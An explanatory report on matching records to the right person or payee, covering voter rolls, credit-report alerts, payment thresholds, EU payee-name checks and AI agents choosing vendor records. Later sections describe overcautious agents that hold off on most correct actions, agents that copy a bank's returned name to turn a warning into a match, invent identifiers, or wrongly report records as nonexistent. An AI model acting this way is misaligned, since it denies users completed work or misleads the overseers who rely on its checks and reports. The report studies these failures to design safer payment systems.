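The match was reasonably good at finding duplicate registrations, since 74 per cent of the pairs had the same digits, but it was nearly useless for finding people who voted twice. Only about 1 in 200 of the pairs in which both registrations had been used belonged to one person, because somebody with two registrations hardly ever uses both, while two different people often both vote.

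Crosscheck recommended cancelling the older registration if the last four Social Security digits and the middle names agreed. Indiana told its local officials to cancel the older registration if it was in Indiana and the name and date of birth matched. Goel and colleagues calculated that cancelling the older registration could block more than 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented. This figure covers only pairs with the same digits (2,542 legitimate votes against 7 double votes), so it doesn't include any false matches. Both registrations belonged to the same person, but that person used the older one. This can happen when someone moves away, registers elsewhere and later comes back. States also disagree about whether the registration date should change when a voter updates an entry.

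If officials had cancelled the older registration in every pair, whatever the digits, they would have put roughly 5,700 legitimate votes at risk. About 3,150 of these belonged to voters whom the program had confused with somebody else, so better matching would have protected them. The other 2,540 or so were in correctly matched pairs, and were at risk because of a bad rule about what to do after a match.

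Some apparent double votes also came from errors in the record. In 2004 a North Carolina politician, Charles Jeter, seemed to have voted in two states because his mother had signed next to his old entry in the South Carolina poll book. Goel and colleagues estimated that at most one voter in 4,000 voted twice in 2012. They add that an error rate of 1.3 per cent in recording who had voted could explain nearly all of these cases. In an audit of Philadelphia poll books, they found a rate of about 1 per cent.

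### TransUnion's sanctions alerts

TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, sold a service that compared only names, without the dates of birth that Crosscheck used. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the service searched a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals for a consumer's first and last name. If both names matched, TransUnion put an alert on the consumer's credit report.

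In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealer in California. After he and his wife agreed a price, the dealer ran a credit check, and the report included an alert that his name matched one on the list. A salesman told Ramirez that the dealer wouldn't sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her own name, and Ramirez later cancelled a trip to Mexico.

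Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. TransUnion had sent 1,853 of their reports to outside businesses in the seven months the case covered. A jury awarded more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then ruled that only those 1,853 people had suffered the kind of harm needed to sue for damages over the accuracy of their files. SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* gives the vote as five to four. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether TransUnion's procedures were reasonable.

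TransUnion argued that its alerts were not literally false because they only reported a "potential match". The Court answered that being called a potential terrorist causes much the same harm as being called a terrorist. A potential match belongs in the review band, where somebody should look for more evidence before acting. But a car dealer has little means of investigating a customer, and doing business with a person on the list is generally illegal, so in practice the alert worked as a rejection.

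Comparing dates of birth as well as names would probably have cleared many of these people, since few people with the same name share a date of birth. This matching failure therefore had a simple remedy that didn't require a better way to compare names.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

Suppose a check estimates a probability *q* that the payee is the right one. Let *L* be the loss if the company pays the wrong payee, and *H* the cost of stopping a correct payment. Paying has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*L*, and stopping has an expected cost of *qH*. Paying is cheaper if

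*q* > *L* / (*L* + *H*).

If the payment to Müller GmbH is 4,800 euros, the company can't recover money from a wrong payee, and a needless delay costs 40 euros, the threshold is 99.2 per cent. For a payment of 48 euros under the same conditions, it is 55 per cent. A single threshold for all payments will therefore be too strict for small ones or too lenient for large ones.

The rule is simpler in match weights. The total weight must exceed log₂(*L*/*H*), which is 6.9 for the larger payment and 0.3 for the smaller one. Each doubling of the amount raises the threshold by one unit. In the customer example, agreement on all three fields gave a total weight of about 2.8, enough for a payment of up to about 280 euros.

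On a list of people the company must not pay, a match stops the payment instead of allowing it. If *q* is now the probability that the payee is on the list, the company should stop the payment when *q* exceeds *H*/(*L* + *H*). When *L* is large, even a small probability is enough to stop a payment, so such lists produce many false alarms. These false alarms are a good reason to collect more evidence before stopping a payment.

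The costs are hard to estimate. Hand and Christen note that doctors struggle to say how much worse it is to miss a disease than to diagnose one that isn't there, and that this is difficult even in finance, where both errors can be measured in money. But the threshold doesn't need to be very precise. If the true cost of a delay were 20 or 80 euros instead of 40, the threshold for the larger payment would be 99.6 or 98.4 per cent.

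It matters more whose losses the company counts. TransUnion and the dealer lost little when an alert was wrong, because most of the harm fell on Ramirez. Similarly, a company that counts only its own time in *H* will choose a threshold that suits it better than it suits its suppliers.

The formula also assumes that *q* is accurate. If a model assigns a probability of nearly 1 to many wrong companies, as Qwen2.5-32B did, no cost calculation can fix the result. The company can test *q* by taking past payments with scores near the threshold and counting how many were matched correctly.

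### How much people can review

A review band adds a third choice, which is to send the case to a person. If a review costs *r* euros and always finds the right answer, the company should review a case only when that is cheaper than both paying and stopping automatically. It should pay automatically when *q* is above 1 − *r*/*L*, stop automatically when *q* is below *r*/*H*, and review everything in between. If a review costs 8 euros, the band for the 4,800-euro payment runs from 20 to 99.8 per cent.

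Such a wide band can easily produce more work than the staff can handle. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 395 blocked actions in the daily example would take 66 hours, or more than nine people working seven-hour days. If the average payment is 4,800 euros, the reviews are still well worth the cost, because they stop wrong payments worth 470,000 euros for about 3,200. If the average were 48 euros, they would barely cover their cost.

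If the company has only one reviewer, who can handle 42 cases a day, it should choose the cases where a review saves the most. The saving is the cost of the better automatic decision minus the cost of the review:

min((1 − *q*)*L*, *qH*) − *r*.

| Payment | Probability of the right payee | Expected cost of paying | Expected cost of stopping | Saving from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 euros | 99% | 48.00 | 39.60 | 31.60 |
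| 480 euros | 95% | 24.00 | 38.00 | 16.00 |
| 4,800 euros | 99.9% | 4.80 | 39.96 | none |
| 48 euros | 90% | 4.80 | 36.00 | none |

The software sorts the day's cases by this saving and gives the reviewer the top 42. For the others, it takes the cheaper automatic decision.

Reviewers make mistakes too. About 4 per cent of Bailey's hand links were wrong, even though the people who made them had trained for about 30 hours, worked independently in pairs and got regular feedback on test cases. An accounts clerk with a long queue will probably do worse, especially if nearly all the alarms are false. Bailey's team gave its reviewers batches with known answers at least once a week, and a company could do the same by adding a few invented wrong payments to the queue.

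A review is also pointless if the reviewer has no more information than the software. In about 65 per cent of Iowa's pairs, at least one state lacked the social security digits, so an official who opened such a case would often have seen only the name and date of birth that had caused the alarm. The cost of a review should include the cost of getting new information, for example by looking up a company number or calling the supplier.

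### Errors that somebody looks for

All these calculations assume that errors are accidental. The check in the daily example accepts 2 per cent of wrong actions, so with 100 honest mistakes a day at 4,800 euros each, the company loses about 9,600 euros a day. An attacker can choose wrong payees that the check is more likely to accept, so the 2 per cent rate may not hold for deliberate attacks.

More formally, let *A*(*x*) be 1 if the check accepts the wrong value *x* and 0 if it rejects it, and let *P*(*x*) be how often *x* occurs among ordinary mistakes. The measured error rate is

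*ε* = Σ *P*(*x*)*A*(*x*).

An attacker can ignore the input distribution *P* and look for any *x* with *A*(*x*) = 1. This changes the distribution, so the average over *P* becomes meaningless, just as agreement on a customer's details stops being useful evidence once an attacker has copied them. A value that never occurs by accident adds nothing to *ε*, so a check can have a measured error rate of zero and still accept a forged name.

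If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 50 attempts. A fixed rule is worse in one respect, because once the attacker finds a name that passes, that name will pass every time until somebody notices. If the company uses a public matching program with its standard settings, the attacker can search for such a name in private.

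Attackers can also exploit thresholds based on cost. If a review costs 8 euros, reviewing a payment of less than 8 euros is never worthwhile, so a fraudster could send a thousand small invoices instead of one large one. The company can prevent this by basing *L* on the total paid to a payee over several months, including the new payment.

The loss from an attack depends on how many payments the attacker can get through and how large each one can be. Unlike a lower average error rate, a daily limit on payments to new payees caps that loss even if the matcher accepts every forged name.

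## What banks' payee-name checks show

Banks run the largest record checks in use. Before a transfer, the payee's bank compares the name the payer entered with the name on the account. The EU calls this Verification of Payee, and Britain and Australia call it Confirmation of Payee. The trusted record is the bank's own register of account holders. Outsiders can't write to it, but a fraudster can open an account under a name that resembles a supplier's.

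Banks in the euro area have had to offer the check at no added cost to the payer since 9 October 2025, according to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025). The European Payments Council, the industry body that runs the common scheme, reports in *EPC Update on Payment Schemes and VOP* (2026) that 2,768 banks and other payment firms had joined by April 2026. Banks in EU countries outside the euro area have until 9 July 2027 to offer the check, according to the software company Mambu.

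### Four possible answers

The European Payments Council's *Verification Of Payee Scheme Rulebook* (2024) describes the process:

1. The payer gives its bank the payee's name and account number, known in Europe as an IBAN.
2. The payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank.
3. The payee's bank compares them with its register and answers. The whole exchange may take five seconds at most, and preferably no more than one.
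4. The payer's bank passes on any answer other than a match, and the payer decides whether to go ahead.

| Answer | Meaning | What the bank must tell the payer |
|---|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account number | No warning required |
| Close match | The name almost fits | The result and the account holder's name |
| No match | The name doesn't fit | The result, and a warning that the money may go to an account the intended payee doesn't hold |
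| Check not possible | The payee's bank can't compare the details or doesn't answer in time | The same warning as for no match |

None of the four answers blocks the payment. Each bank chooses the wording of its messages, according to the European Payments Council's *How should the PSPs inform the requesters (payers)*. For a future-dated transfer, the bank runs the check before the payer authorises it, not on the day the money moves.

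A match means only that the payee name and account number belong together. If an agent mistakenly picks Müller Holding GmbH and its account number from the vendor file, the bank will report a match and the money will go to the wrong company. The check is much better at catching an invoice that combines the real supplier's name with a fraudster's account number.

### Each bank sets its own criteria

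The EU's Instant Payments Regulation, the law behind the check, gives only examples of near matches, such as differences in accents or transliteration, or between the name people habitually use and the one on their formal documents. The Council's additional recommendations also cover special characters, honorifics and titles. But the payee's bank may apply its own criteria and is liable for the answer, as the Euro Banking Association's *A match made in heaven?* explains. Practitioners from 20 institutions contributed to this note shortly before the launch.

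Banks can therefore give different answers for the same two names. Suppose a payer types "Rossì" and the account holder's name is "Rossi". A bank that removes accents before comparing will report a match. A bank that treats an accent as a near match, as the law's example suggests, will report a close match and show the payer "Rossi". Banks may disagree about "Müller GmbH" and "Mueller GmbH" in the same way.

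An accent in a payee's name may not reach the payee's bank, because banks may have to convert special characters. In the European Payments Council's *Verification Of Payee scheme Rulebook 2024 Public Consultation comments* (2024), the clearing company EBA Clearing proposed a wider character set to avoid these conversions. The Council kept the Latin character set common in international payments and let banks agree among themselves to use others.

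Britain chose less freedom. Sis ID's *Name Matching* reports that the British scheme, launched in 2020, imposed strict matching rules. Sis ID, which sells payee checks, also argues that liability makes European banks defensive, so they issue more warnings than they need to. This seems plausible, because a wrong "match" can cost the bank money, while most of the cost of a needless warning falls on the payer and the supplier. (Between banks, the rulebook caps compensation at the amount of the payment, unless the bank at fault acted deliberately.)

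When paying a company, the payer can avoid the name comparison by sending a VAT number or a Legal Entity Identifier, a worldwide code for organisations, if its bank offers the option. The code either matches or doesn't, so the check can't return "close match". The check only works if the payee's bank has the code in its system. The Council's draft would still have required the name. The Swedish Bankers Association objected that Nordic services already used account and identification numbers with "100% accuracy", and the final version allows the code alone.

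### Where the comparison goes wrong

The first problem on the Euro Banking Association's list is small differences in company names, such as "ABC Ltd" versus "ABC Limited". A simple normalisation rule would fix these, but nothing requires every bank to use one.

Trade names are harder to check because a company may send invoices under a brand or branch name while its bank has only the legal name on record. One contributor to the consultation wanted banks to register every alias that payers had recently used for a customer. The European Payments Council replied that best practices weren't part of the rulebook, but that it would consider a clarification paper. A separate plan to include trade names in the Council's rulebooks won't take effect until 2027 at the earliest, according to the ECB's *Status of past ERPB recommendations*. Until then, the Euro Banking Association recommends that companies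 print the correct payee name on their invoices and ask customers to use that exact name.

Long names can also be cut off before they are compared. The check allows 140 characters, but an ordinary euro transfer allows only 70, and paper forms may allow fewer. A 95-character legal name may therefore lose its last 25 characters. If the names of two companies in a group differ only after the seventieth character, their shortened names are identical.

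Virtual IBANs cause another kind of mismatch. A virtual IBAN is an account number that routes payments to a main account, and a corporate group might use a separate one for each subsidiary. The payer enters the subsidiary's name, but the bank may compare it with the main account holder's name and report no match. The same can happen when one firm collects payments for another. Banks can prevent this by also storing the affiliates' names.

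Payers who often see warnings about trivial differences may start to ignore all warnings. The Euro Banking Association raised this concern before the launch, so it is a prediction rather than a finding, but reviewers do tend to ignore alarms when most of them are false.

Of these problems, only the mismatch between "Ltd" and "Limited" is mainly a fault in comparing two strings. The bank often lacks the name it needs to check trade names and virtual accounts, and the payment format cuts off long names. The problems with missing and shortened names count against the claim that matching is the bottleneck, although the note has no information on how often each one occurs.

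The 2026 changes to the rulebook don't set a common matching standard. Version 1.1, in force since 20 September, contains corrections and clarifications. Version 2.0 is planned for publication on 27 November 2026 and would take effect a year later. The European Payments Council put 27 change requests for it out to consultation, and highlighted those that would provide more detailed reasons when a check isn't possible and extend the scheme to more countries and payment types. A separate proposal would lengthen the name field in transfers to 140 characters. The council's *Guidelines to support an optional exchange of data sets* (2026) offer banks optional templates for inquiries and refund requests.

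### Warnings and prevented losses

Official reports on these checks count requests and warnings more often than money saved. To get from one to the other, let *W* be the number of warnings, *s* the share that concern a wrong payee, *h* the share of those in which the payer stops because of the warning, *r* the share of the money that would have come back anyway, and *v* the average payment. If the amounts are similar across cases, the prevented loss is roughly

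*W* × *s* × *h* × (1 − *r*) × *v*.

A large *W* is therefore compatible with almost no prevented loss if most warnings are false or payers ignore them.

Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports 57.4 million requests from October 2025 to the end of February 2026, or about 400,000 a day. The Latvian central bank runs the service for banks in several countries, though two of Latvia's major banks use another provider. In a survey, 68 per cent of Latvia's population had noticed the check, and half of those said that it or a similar service had helped prevent incorrect transfers. However, people who correct a mismatch can't always tell whether the money would have gone to the wrong account. The central bank gives neither the number of mismatches nor the amounts of money in those transfers.

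Green and Abbott (2025), in *ScotPayments*, report Scottish government figures showing that eight public-sector customers had run 15,578 checks. The checks were mostly useful when customers set up a new payee or changed an existing payee's details. In 2025, roughly 10 per cent of checks returned "no match". This category includes names the service couldn't check, which the EU reports separately, so the rate isn't directly comparable with European rates.

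In 12 per cent of the Scottish mismatches, or about 1.2 per cent of all checks, the account didn't exist. The money would have come back, so *r* is 1 and the prevented loss is zero. The customers still saved about 60 hours of staff time. One of them had no returned payments between August and December 2024, after having some in the same months of 2023. That is good evidence of fewer errors, but returned payments are a poor measure of fraud because a payment to a fraudster's working account doesn't normally bounce.

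Green and Abbott also say that roughly 5 per cent of all checks should prompt an inquiry into possible fraud, but they don't report how many inquiries found fraud. They cite the trade body UK Finance, which says the industry prevented £1.6 billion of fraud in Britain in 2020. That total includes fraud stopped by detection systems and other warnings, so it doesn't show how much Confirmation of Payee prevented.

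Data from Australia's first year of Confirmation of Payee come closest to showing what payers do after a warning. According to Australian Payments Plus' *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026), Australians used the service more than 150 million times. At one financial institution, customers abandoned more than 570,000 payments after a "no match". More than 10,000 of these were to accounts listed by the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange, through which the industry shares information about crime.

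Those 10,000 payments are the best evidence here that a payee check stops fraud, since many of them would probably have gone to criminals. They are only about 1.8 per cent of the abandoned payments. Some of the others may have been going to fraudulent accounts that weren't on the list yet. Some payers probably corrected a typing error and tried again, and others may have given up on a legitimate payment. Australian Payments Plus, which runs the service, doesn't say how many payments belong in each group or how much money was involved.

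The bank Westpac says the payee-name check has saved its customers millions, and that losses from payment redirection scams fell over the year. Australian banks introduced the check as part of a wider anti-scam campaign, so the fall may have several causes. Comparing similar customers with and without the check would show more clearly how much it contributed.

In the Australian figures, customers also spent about three times as long on a "no match" as on a "match". This suggests that many were still paying attention to the warnings, although a warning may also take longer to read than a confirmation.

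A payee-name check can produce fewer warnings without becoming more accurate. LUXHUB's *VOP user group 7 EPC scheme PVP updates* describes the first 100 days of a platform that answers name-check requests on behalf of banks. The rate of positive answers rose above 90 per cent after the banks improved their data and LUXHUB adjusted its matching rules. Better data probably removed real errors, but looser rules would also have raised the rate, even if they had let more wrong payees through.

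### What a close match gives away

In the EU, if the name a payer enters is a close match, the check reveals the account holder's actual name. This helps an honest payer who has misspelt the name, but also anyone who has an account number and wants to know whose it is.

A fraudster who doesn't know the name on an account can type in common names until one is close enough for the bank to show the exact name. If each guess has an independent chance *c* of counting as a close match, this takes 1/*c* guesses on average. With a strict rule and a chance of 1 in 10,000, the average is 10,000 guesses. If the bank accepts a shared surname as close and the chance rises to 1 in 100, the average falls to 100. The fraudster could then use the exact name in a forged letter or a telephone call.

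Numeral, which sells payment software, warns that payers can collect names in this way if banks define close matches too loosely. The Paypers' *iPiD launches AI name matching solution for payee verification* adds that lenient matching could breach the EU's data protection law by exposing names unnecessarily. If a bank is too strict, honest misspellings become "no match" and the payer doesn't learn what was wrong. The close match is a kind of review band, but banks have to consider privacy as well as the cost of payment errors when they set its lower limit.

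Banks are reluctant to call a doubtful pair of names a match because they fear liability, and reluctant to call it a close match because they fear disclosing private information. Together, these concerns may lead them to answer "no match" in doubtful cases, which would add to the false alarms.

The rulebook tries to limit abuse by other means. Payers may use the check only for payments they intend to make, and their banks must make reasonable efforts to detect and act against misuse. The payer's bank may store the answer only to inform the payer or settle a dispute. If an account has several holders, the payee's bank may reveal only the one the payer asked about. These rules are hard to enforce because someone trying to discover account holders' names looks much like a careful customer who abandons a payment after a warning.

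They also don't settle how to handle people who must keep their identity secret. An anonymous contributor to the consultation asked how a bank should respond for a customer with a protected identity. The European Payments Council replied that only payment firms were parties to the scheme and didn't propose a special response for such customers.

FF News reported that the design agreed by Australia's industry instead uses one central service to compare names, and shows the payer the account holder's name after a full match as well as a close one. A central service can apply the same criteria to everyone and could, in principle, detect someone who tries many names at different banks. But when the rules for a match allow some variation, showing the name after a full match reveals more than just confirming the match.

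### When an agent is the payer

All these messages are meant for a person to read. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, Pape (2026) reports that, according to two industry leaders, banks didn't build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. PYMNTS's *Europe's Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) describes account checks moving into treasury platforms and interfaces for other programs. An agent that prepares payments there could receive the bank's answer before any person does. Neither report measures how agents respond to such answers, so the likely problems have to be inferred from rules written for people and companies.

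The rulebook defines the payer as a natural or legal person who intends to pay, "directly or indirectly", so a company that lets an agent enter its transfers is presumably still the payer. If the bank sends a warning to the agent, it may have done its duty even if nobody at the company has read the warning. The payment firm Convera states in *How do “close match” results work in Verification of Payee (VoP)?* that the client must review and confirm the different name or cancel the payment. An agent with access to the "confirm" button could confirm the name in a fraction of a second, without the judgment the rule is meant to ensure.

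A greater risk is that an agent will copy the returned name into the payment. Valyuz's *Beneficiary Name Verification (from 5 October 2025)* reproduces a typical close-match message, which gives the account holder's name and then warns what may happen "if you proceed without making changes". An agent trying to complete its task may take this as a suggestion to change the name and rerun the check.

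If an agent copies the name that the bank returned and checks again, the second check will almost certainly return a match, because the name now comes from the register that the bank compares it with. As with any copied field, the match is no evidence that the payee is the right one. Suppose a forged invoice from "Müller GmbH" lists an account that the fraudster opened in the name of "Müller Handel GmbH". The bank reports a close match and returns the full name. If the agent copies it, the log shows a successful check, and the difference between the names, which was the only sign of trouble, has disappeared.

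An agent may still need to correct a genuine misspelling. In the consultation, the consultancy Quad Solutions proposed a message telling payers to cancel the payment, verify the name and account number from a secure source, and resubmit it. An agent could do the same by looking up both the returned name and the account number in the company's vendor file. If the file lists Mueller GmbH with that number, the agent can reasonably retry with the stored name. If it lists a different number or has no such supplier, an employee should call the supplier on a number already on file. The log should keep the results of both the first check and any retry.

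An agent that keeps trying other spellings until one matches could make 50 attempts in about four minutes, at five seconds per check. Even if the agent means no harm, this would look to the bank like someone trying to find out account holders' names, and the bank could reasonably restrict the company's access. Retrying makes sense after a timeout, because the payee's bank hasn't answered yet, and the rulebook lets the payer's bank offer a retry.

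If close matches keep holding up invoices, a developer who is tired of the warnings may add a rule that accepts them all. A tired clerk ignores some warnings but still notices a few odd names, whereas the rule would override every warning. Before adding it, the company should find out why the warnings occur. If a supplier's invoices always show a trade name, correcting its entry in the vendor file removes the need for a general exception.

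A company can also lack this check without realizing it. EU law lets business customers opt out of the check for payments they submit in a batch, and a company may have opted out years before it lets an agent prepare the batches. Opting out was easier to justify when an employee reviewed each payee. If an agent now chooses the payees, the company should either opt back in or compare every account number with its vendor file before sending the batch.

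## From a match to an action: choosing one record and using its identifier

An agent can choose the right payment tool, enter the right amount and still pay the wrong firm, because it picked the wrong line in the vendor file. Suresh Babu and Indukuri call this an entity binding failure. Binding means fixing a reference such as "Müller GmbH" to one record before acting. If the agent chooses tool *t* and record *e*, and the right choices are *t*₀ and *e*₀, a binding failure is a call with

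*t* = *t*₀ and *e* ≠ *e*₀.

### The right tool and the wrong record

To measure these failures, Suresh Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 short tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. Each task gave the model an instruction, some tools and a list of records, often including decoys such as a second Alex. A few instructions, such as "delete the old launch plan", matched several records equally well, so the only right response was to ask which one was meant. Five models (two from Amazon's Nova family, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) did every task with each of six methods, for 300 runs per method.

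Four of the methods required the model to act at once. The other two let it hold off. With the confidence gate, for example, the agent may act only if the best candidate's score *s*₁ is high enough and clearly above the runner-up's score *s*₂:

*s*₁ > *τ* and *s*₁ − *s*₂ > *δ*.

The second condition matters for similar names. The Jaro-Winkler scores of the supplier and its parent company differ by only 0.01, so any larger margin *δ* would stop the payment. (In the experiment the models compared the candidates themselves, following a prompt, and no separate program calculated scores.)

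| Method | Right action | Wrong record | Held off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once, with all tools | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Act at once, with tools filtered by relevance | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Act at once, with tools filtered by what the task needs next | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Act at once, with a list of retrieved candidates | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Record and written evidence required before acting | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

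No run used the wrong tool. The confidence gate prevented all 78 wrong actions that the first method made in its 300 runs, but it also blocked 127 correct ones. It declined to act in 205 runs, although the reported rates imply that only 25 had no single right record. The paper reports no unnecessary questions, but it counts only tasks with one plausible candidate. An accounts department using this gate would have to answer about two questions for every three requests. The comparison also favours the gate in one respect, because the other methods had to choose a record even when none was right.

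Similar names caused few of the errors. When the models had to act immediately, with all tools available, they failed every time on instructions with no single right record and on calendar tasks that depended on the time or occasion of an event. These two groups made up 65 of the 78 errors. The models chose the wrong record in 20 per cent of the runs with colliding names, but never when the difficulty came from near-duplicate records or similar customer accounts. Most failures were therefore about what the user meant, and comparing names better wouldn't fix them.

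A deployed system shows the same kind of failure on a small scale. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested an agent in client-management software with the agent's own safeguards switched off. The software's ordinary checks stopped most violations, but in 25 trials they allowed two changes to the wrong record because the user had permission to make the changes and the data was well formed.

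### When the agent doesn't see the right record

Agents can also fail to find a record that exists. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company in which 11 agents from six departments work through 300 tasks. In one task, the agent had to update an existing incident, INC_051. It searched with a function that expected a different kind of number, found nothing, concluded that the incident didn't exist, and created a new one, INC_101. The other agents then linked an article to INC_101, sent an email about it and arranged a meeting, while INC_051 remained unchanged.

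Several models made this mistake, with knowledge articles as well as incidents. It would be worse in a vendor file, where an agent that can't find "Müller GmbH" might create a supplier with that name and the bank account printed on the invoice. If the invoice is forged, the trusted record now contains the fraudster's account, and later invoices with the same details will pass the check.

A lookup can also hide a second record that fits just as well. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched. They varied only what the search returned:

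| What the search returned | 36 earlier models acted | Three newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

When the search returned a count, the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra) opened the second reservation every time and then didn't cancel either. Without a count, they acted as if there were only one reservation. Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent can do better in that situation. If every permitted lookup gives the same results whether one record matches or two, an agent must act equally often in both cases until it asks the user something.

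The researchers then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a benchmark for retail agents. When the lookup returned that customer first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol did so in 18 of 80. Lookups that return only the first match seem to be rare outside benchmarks, since the researchers found four clear cases among 418 tools. It is more common for a tool to return several matches but leave out the rest without saying so. In their sample of tools for connecting agents to other programs, about two in five of those that limit the number of results gave no indication that more existed. Usually the underlying service had supplied that information and the tool had dropped it.

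### Resolving the payee once

A company can avoid much of this by matching the name once and using the resulting identifier from then on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, describes such a sequence for agents that query company databases. Applied to the payment, it goes like this:

1. **Retrieve the candidates.** The software searches the vendor file for entries that could be "Müller GmbH" and that the employee is allowed to see. It also counts them, so that nothing drops off the end of the list unnoticed.
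2. **Resolve the name.** Writing ü as ue leaves Mueller GmbH as the only entry with the same canonical form. The software then compares the tax number and bank account on the invoice with that entry.
3. **Stop if more than one candidate remains.** The software asks the employee and does nothing else until it has an answer.
4. **Bind.** The software stores the supplier's number, say 10482, where the model can't change it.
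5. **Execute with the stored values.** The payment program opens entry 10482 and takes the payee's name and account number from there.

The agent's string, "Müller GmbH", now remains only in the log. No later program has to interpret it, which prevents attacks that rely on two programs normalising a name differently. The bank receives "Mueller GmbH" and the account number on file, reports a match, and 4,800 euros go to the supplier. The vendor file doesn't contain the payment amount, so the software checks the amount against the purchase order.

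If the agent had proposed Müller Holding GmbH, the software would have found at the second step that the tax number and account on the invoice didn't match that entry. It would also have stopped a forged invoice with the supplier's name and a fraudster's account at that step. Even if the software had skipped that comparison, the money would have gone to the account on file.

Ahmed wants the software to check permissions before it shows any candidates, because a question such as "do you mean A or B?" reveals that both exist. But hiding candidates can make a wrong match look unique. Suppose a clerk may see only companies that belong to a corporate group, and the list of those companies includes Müller Holding GmbH but omits its subsidiary, Mueller GmbH, by mistake. The parent is then the only visible candidate, and software that accepts any unique match will choose it. The software should count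 matches in the whole file, even if it shows only some of them, or require a second field to match.

In a small test with invented data, Ahmed compared an agent built in stages like these with one that turned each question straight into a database query. The staged agent reached the right outcome on 95 per cent of 21 questions, and the direct one on 43 per cent. On the questions that both answered, each was 90 per cent accurate. The whole gain came from refusing or stopping when the request was forbidden, ambiguous or impossible to answer, which the direct agent could not do.

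### Asking which one

Since questions take up people's time, a company needs a rule for when an agent should ask one. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, has a sensible rule that the agent should clear up any ambiguity before an action that changes data or can't be undone, and after a failed lookup, but needn't for a simple lookup. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) includes a riskier rule, which an agent wrote for itself after an email failed. If several contacts match a name, the agent picks one by exact name, same city or most recent contact, logs the choice, and asks only if it still can't decide. Its choices would be consistent and easy to audit, but with one Müller GmbH in Berlin and another in Munich, it could pay the wrong firm because the company dealt with that one last.

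Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Finbot*, measured how much asking helps. Their assistant answers customers' questions about payments, and first has to find out which payment the customer means. In 224 test cases with eight possible payments each, language models played the customers, a quarter of whom confidently misremembered one detail. The two figures in each cell are for customers played by Claude Haiku 5.5 and by Llama 3.3 70B:

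| Method | Right payment | Wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| Up to two questions, then take the best guess | 74% / 79% | 26% / 21% |
| Up to two questions, then the customer confirms one of the best two | 49% / 66% | 2.2% / 4.0% |
| One question about the most varied detail, then the same confirmation | 50% / 66% | 2.2% / 4.0% |
| No questions, the customer picks from all eight | 60% / 81% | 1.8% / 3.6% |

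Confirmation removed most of the errors but left many cases unresolved. How the questions were chosen mattered much less. Asking two questions chosen by calculating their expected benefit did no better than asking one about the detail that differed most among the candidates. Showing the whole list did better than either, at least with eight entries. For three similar suppliers, the software can show all three with their towns and tax numbers, so that the employee can compare them with the invoice.

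Asking a question helps only if the answer can distinguish between the candidate records. In the retail test by Zhao and colleagues, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol made 14 changes to the wrong account after raising a doubt about it. Ten of these changes followed an answer that couldn't have singled out one account. In the other four cases, the user had simply told the agent to continue with an account that the agent had called verified.

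Caution can also keep agents from completing most tasks. When the lookup returned both customers, the same two models never changed the wrong account, but they completed only 11 of 80 tasks. They usually waited for an email address that the simulated customer didn't have.

Showing a list is fine when the person choosing is an employee who may see every entry, but it is a problem when that person is a customer. With all matches visible, the 13 earlier models revealed the other customer's data in 30 to 39 per cent of conversations. Hiding part of the house number reduced these leaks but led agents to read out both street names in their questions, which revealed the other customer's street in about two thirds of the relevant conversations.

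The best design returned no candidates until the customer supplied a street that matched one of them. With this design, agents completed 66.5 per cent of the tasks, about the same as when only one customer had that name, and no data leaked. This result assumes that the customer is honest and knows the street. Anyone else who knows the street would also pass, so the company still has to authenticate its customers.

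### One match, several, none or no answer

A record check should distinguish four outcomes, because each calls for a different next step:

| Outcome | In the Müller case | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| One match | Mueller GmbH fits by name, tax number and account | Bind to its number, then check the amount and the agent's permission |
| Several matches | Two entries fit, or one fits by name alone | Stop and ask for a detail that separates the candidates |
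| No match | No entry fits | Don't pay and don't create a supplier; send the case to the people who approve new suppliers |
| Check unavailable | The vendor file doesn't respond | Hold the payment and repeat the same lookup later |

The last two are easy to confuse, and agents also infer too much from "not found". In an experiment in *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026), a tool reported only that it hadn't found a job's identifier in the one place it had searched. In 102 replies, Qwen 3 32B and Mistral told the user that the job didn't exist. The response to a failed search should therefore include where the software looked and which field it used. These details might also have helped the agent that searched for INC_051 with the wrong function.

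Treating an unavailable check as a match would be worse than a needless delay, because an attacker could then get payments through by overloading the lookup.

It is less clear whether the software should return near-matches after a failed search. tianpan.co's *The Hallucinated Tool Argument That Passed Schema Validation* describes an agent that invents the order number ORD-739241, gets an error, and tries ORD-739242 and then ORD-739243. The post recommends returning a "not found" status, a few similar entries from the real data and an instruction to ask the user. An honest agent that has misspelt a name can then ask the employee whether they meant one of those entries.

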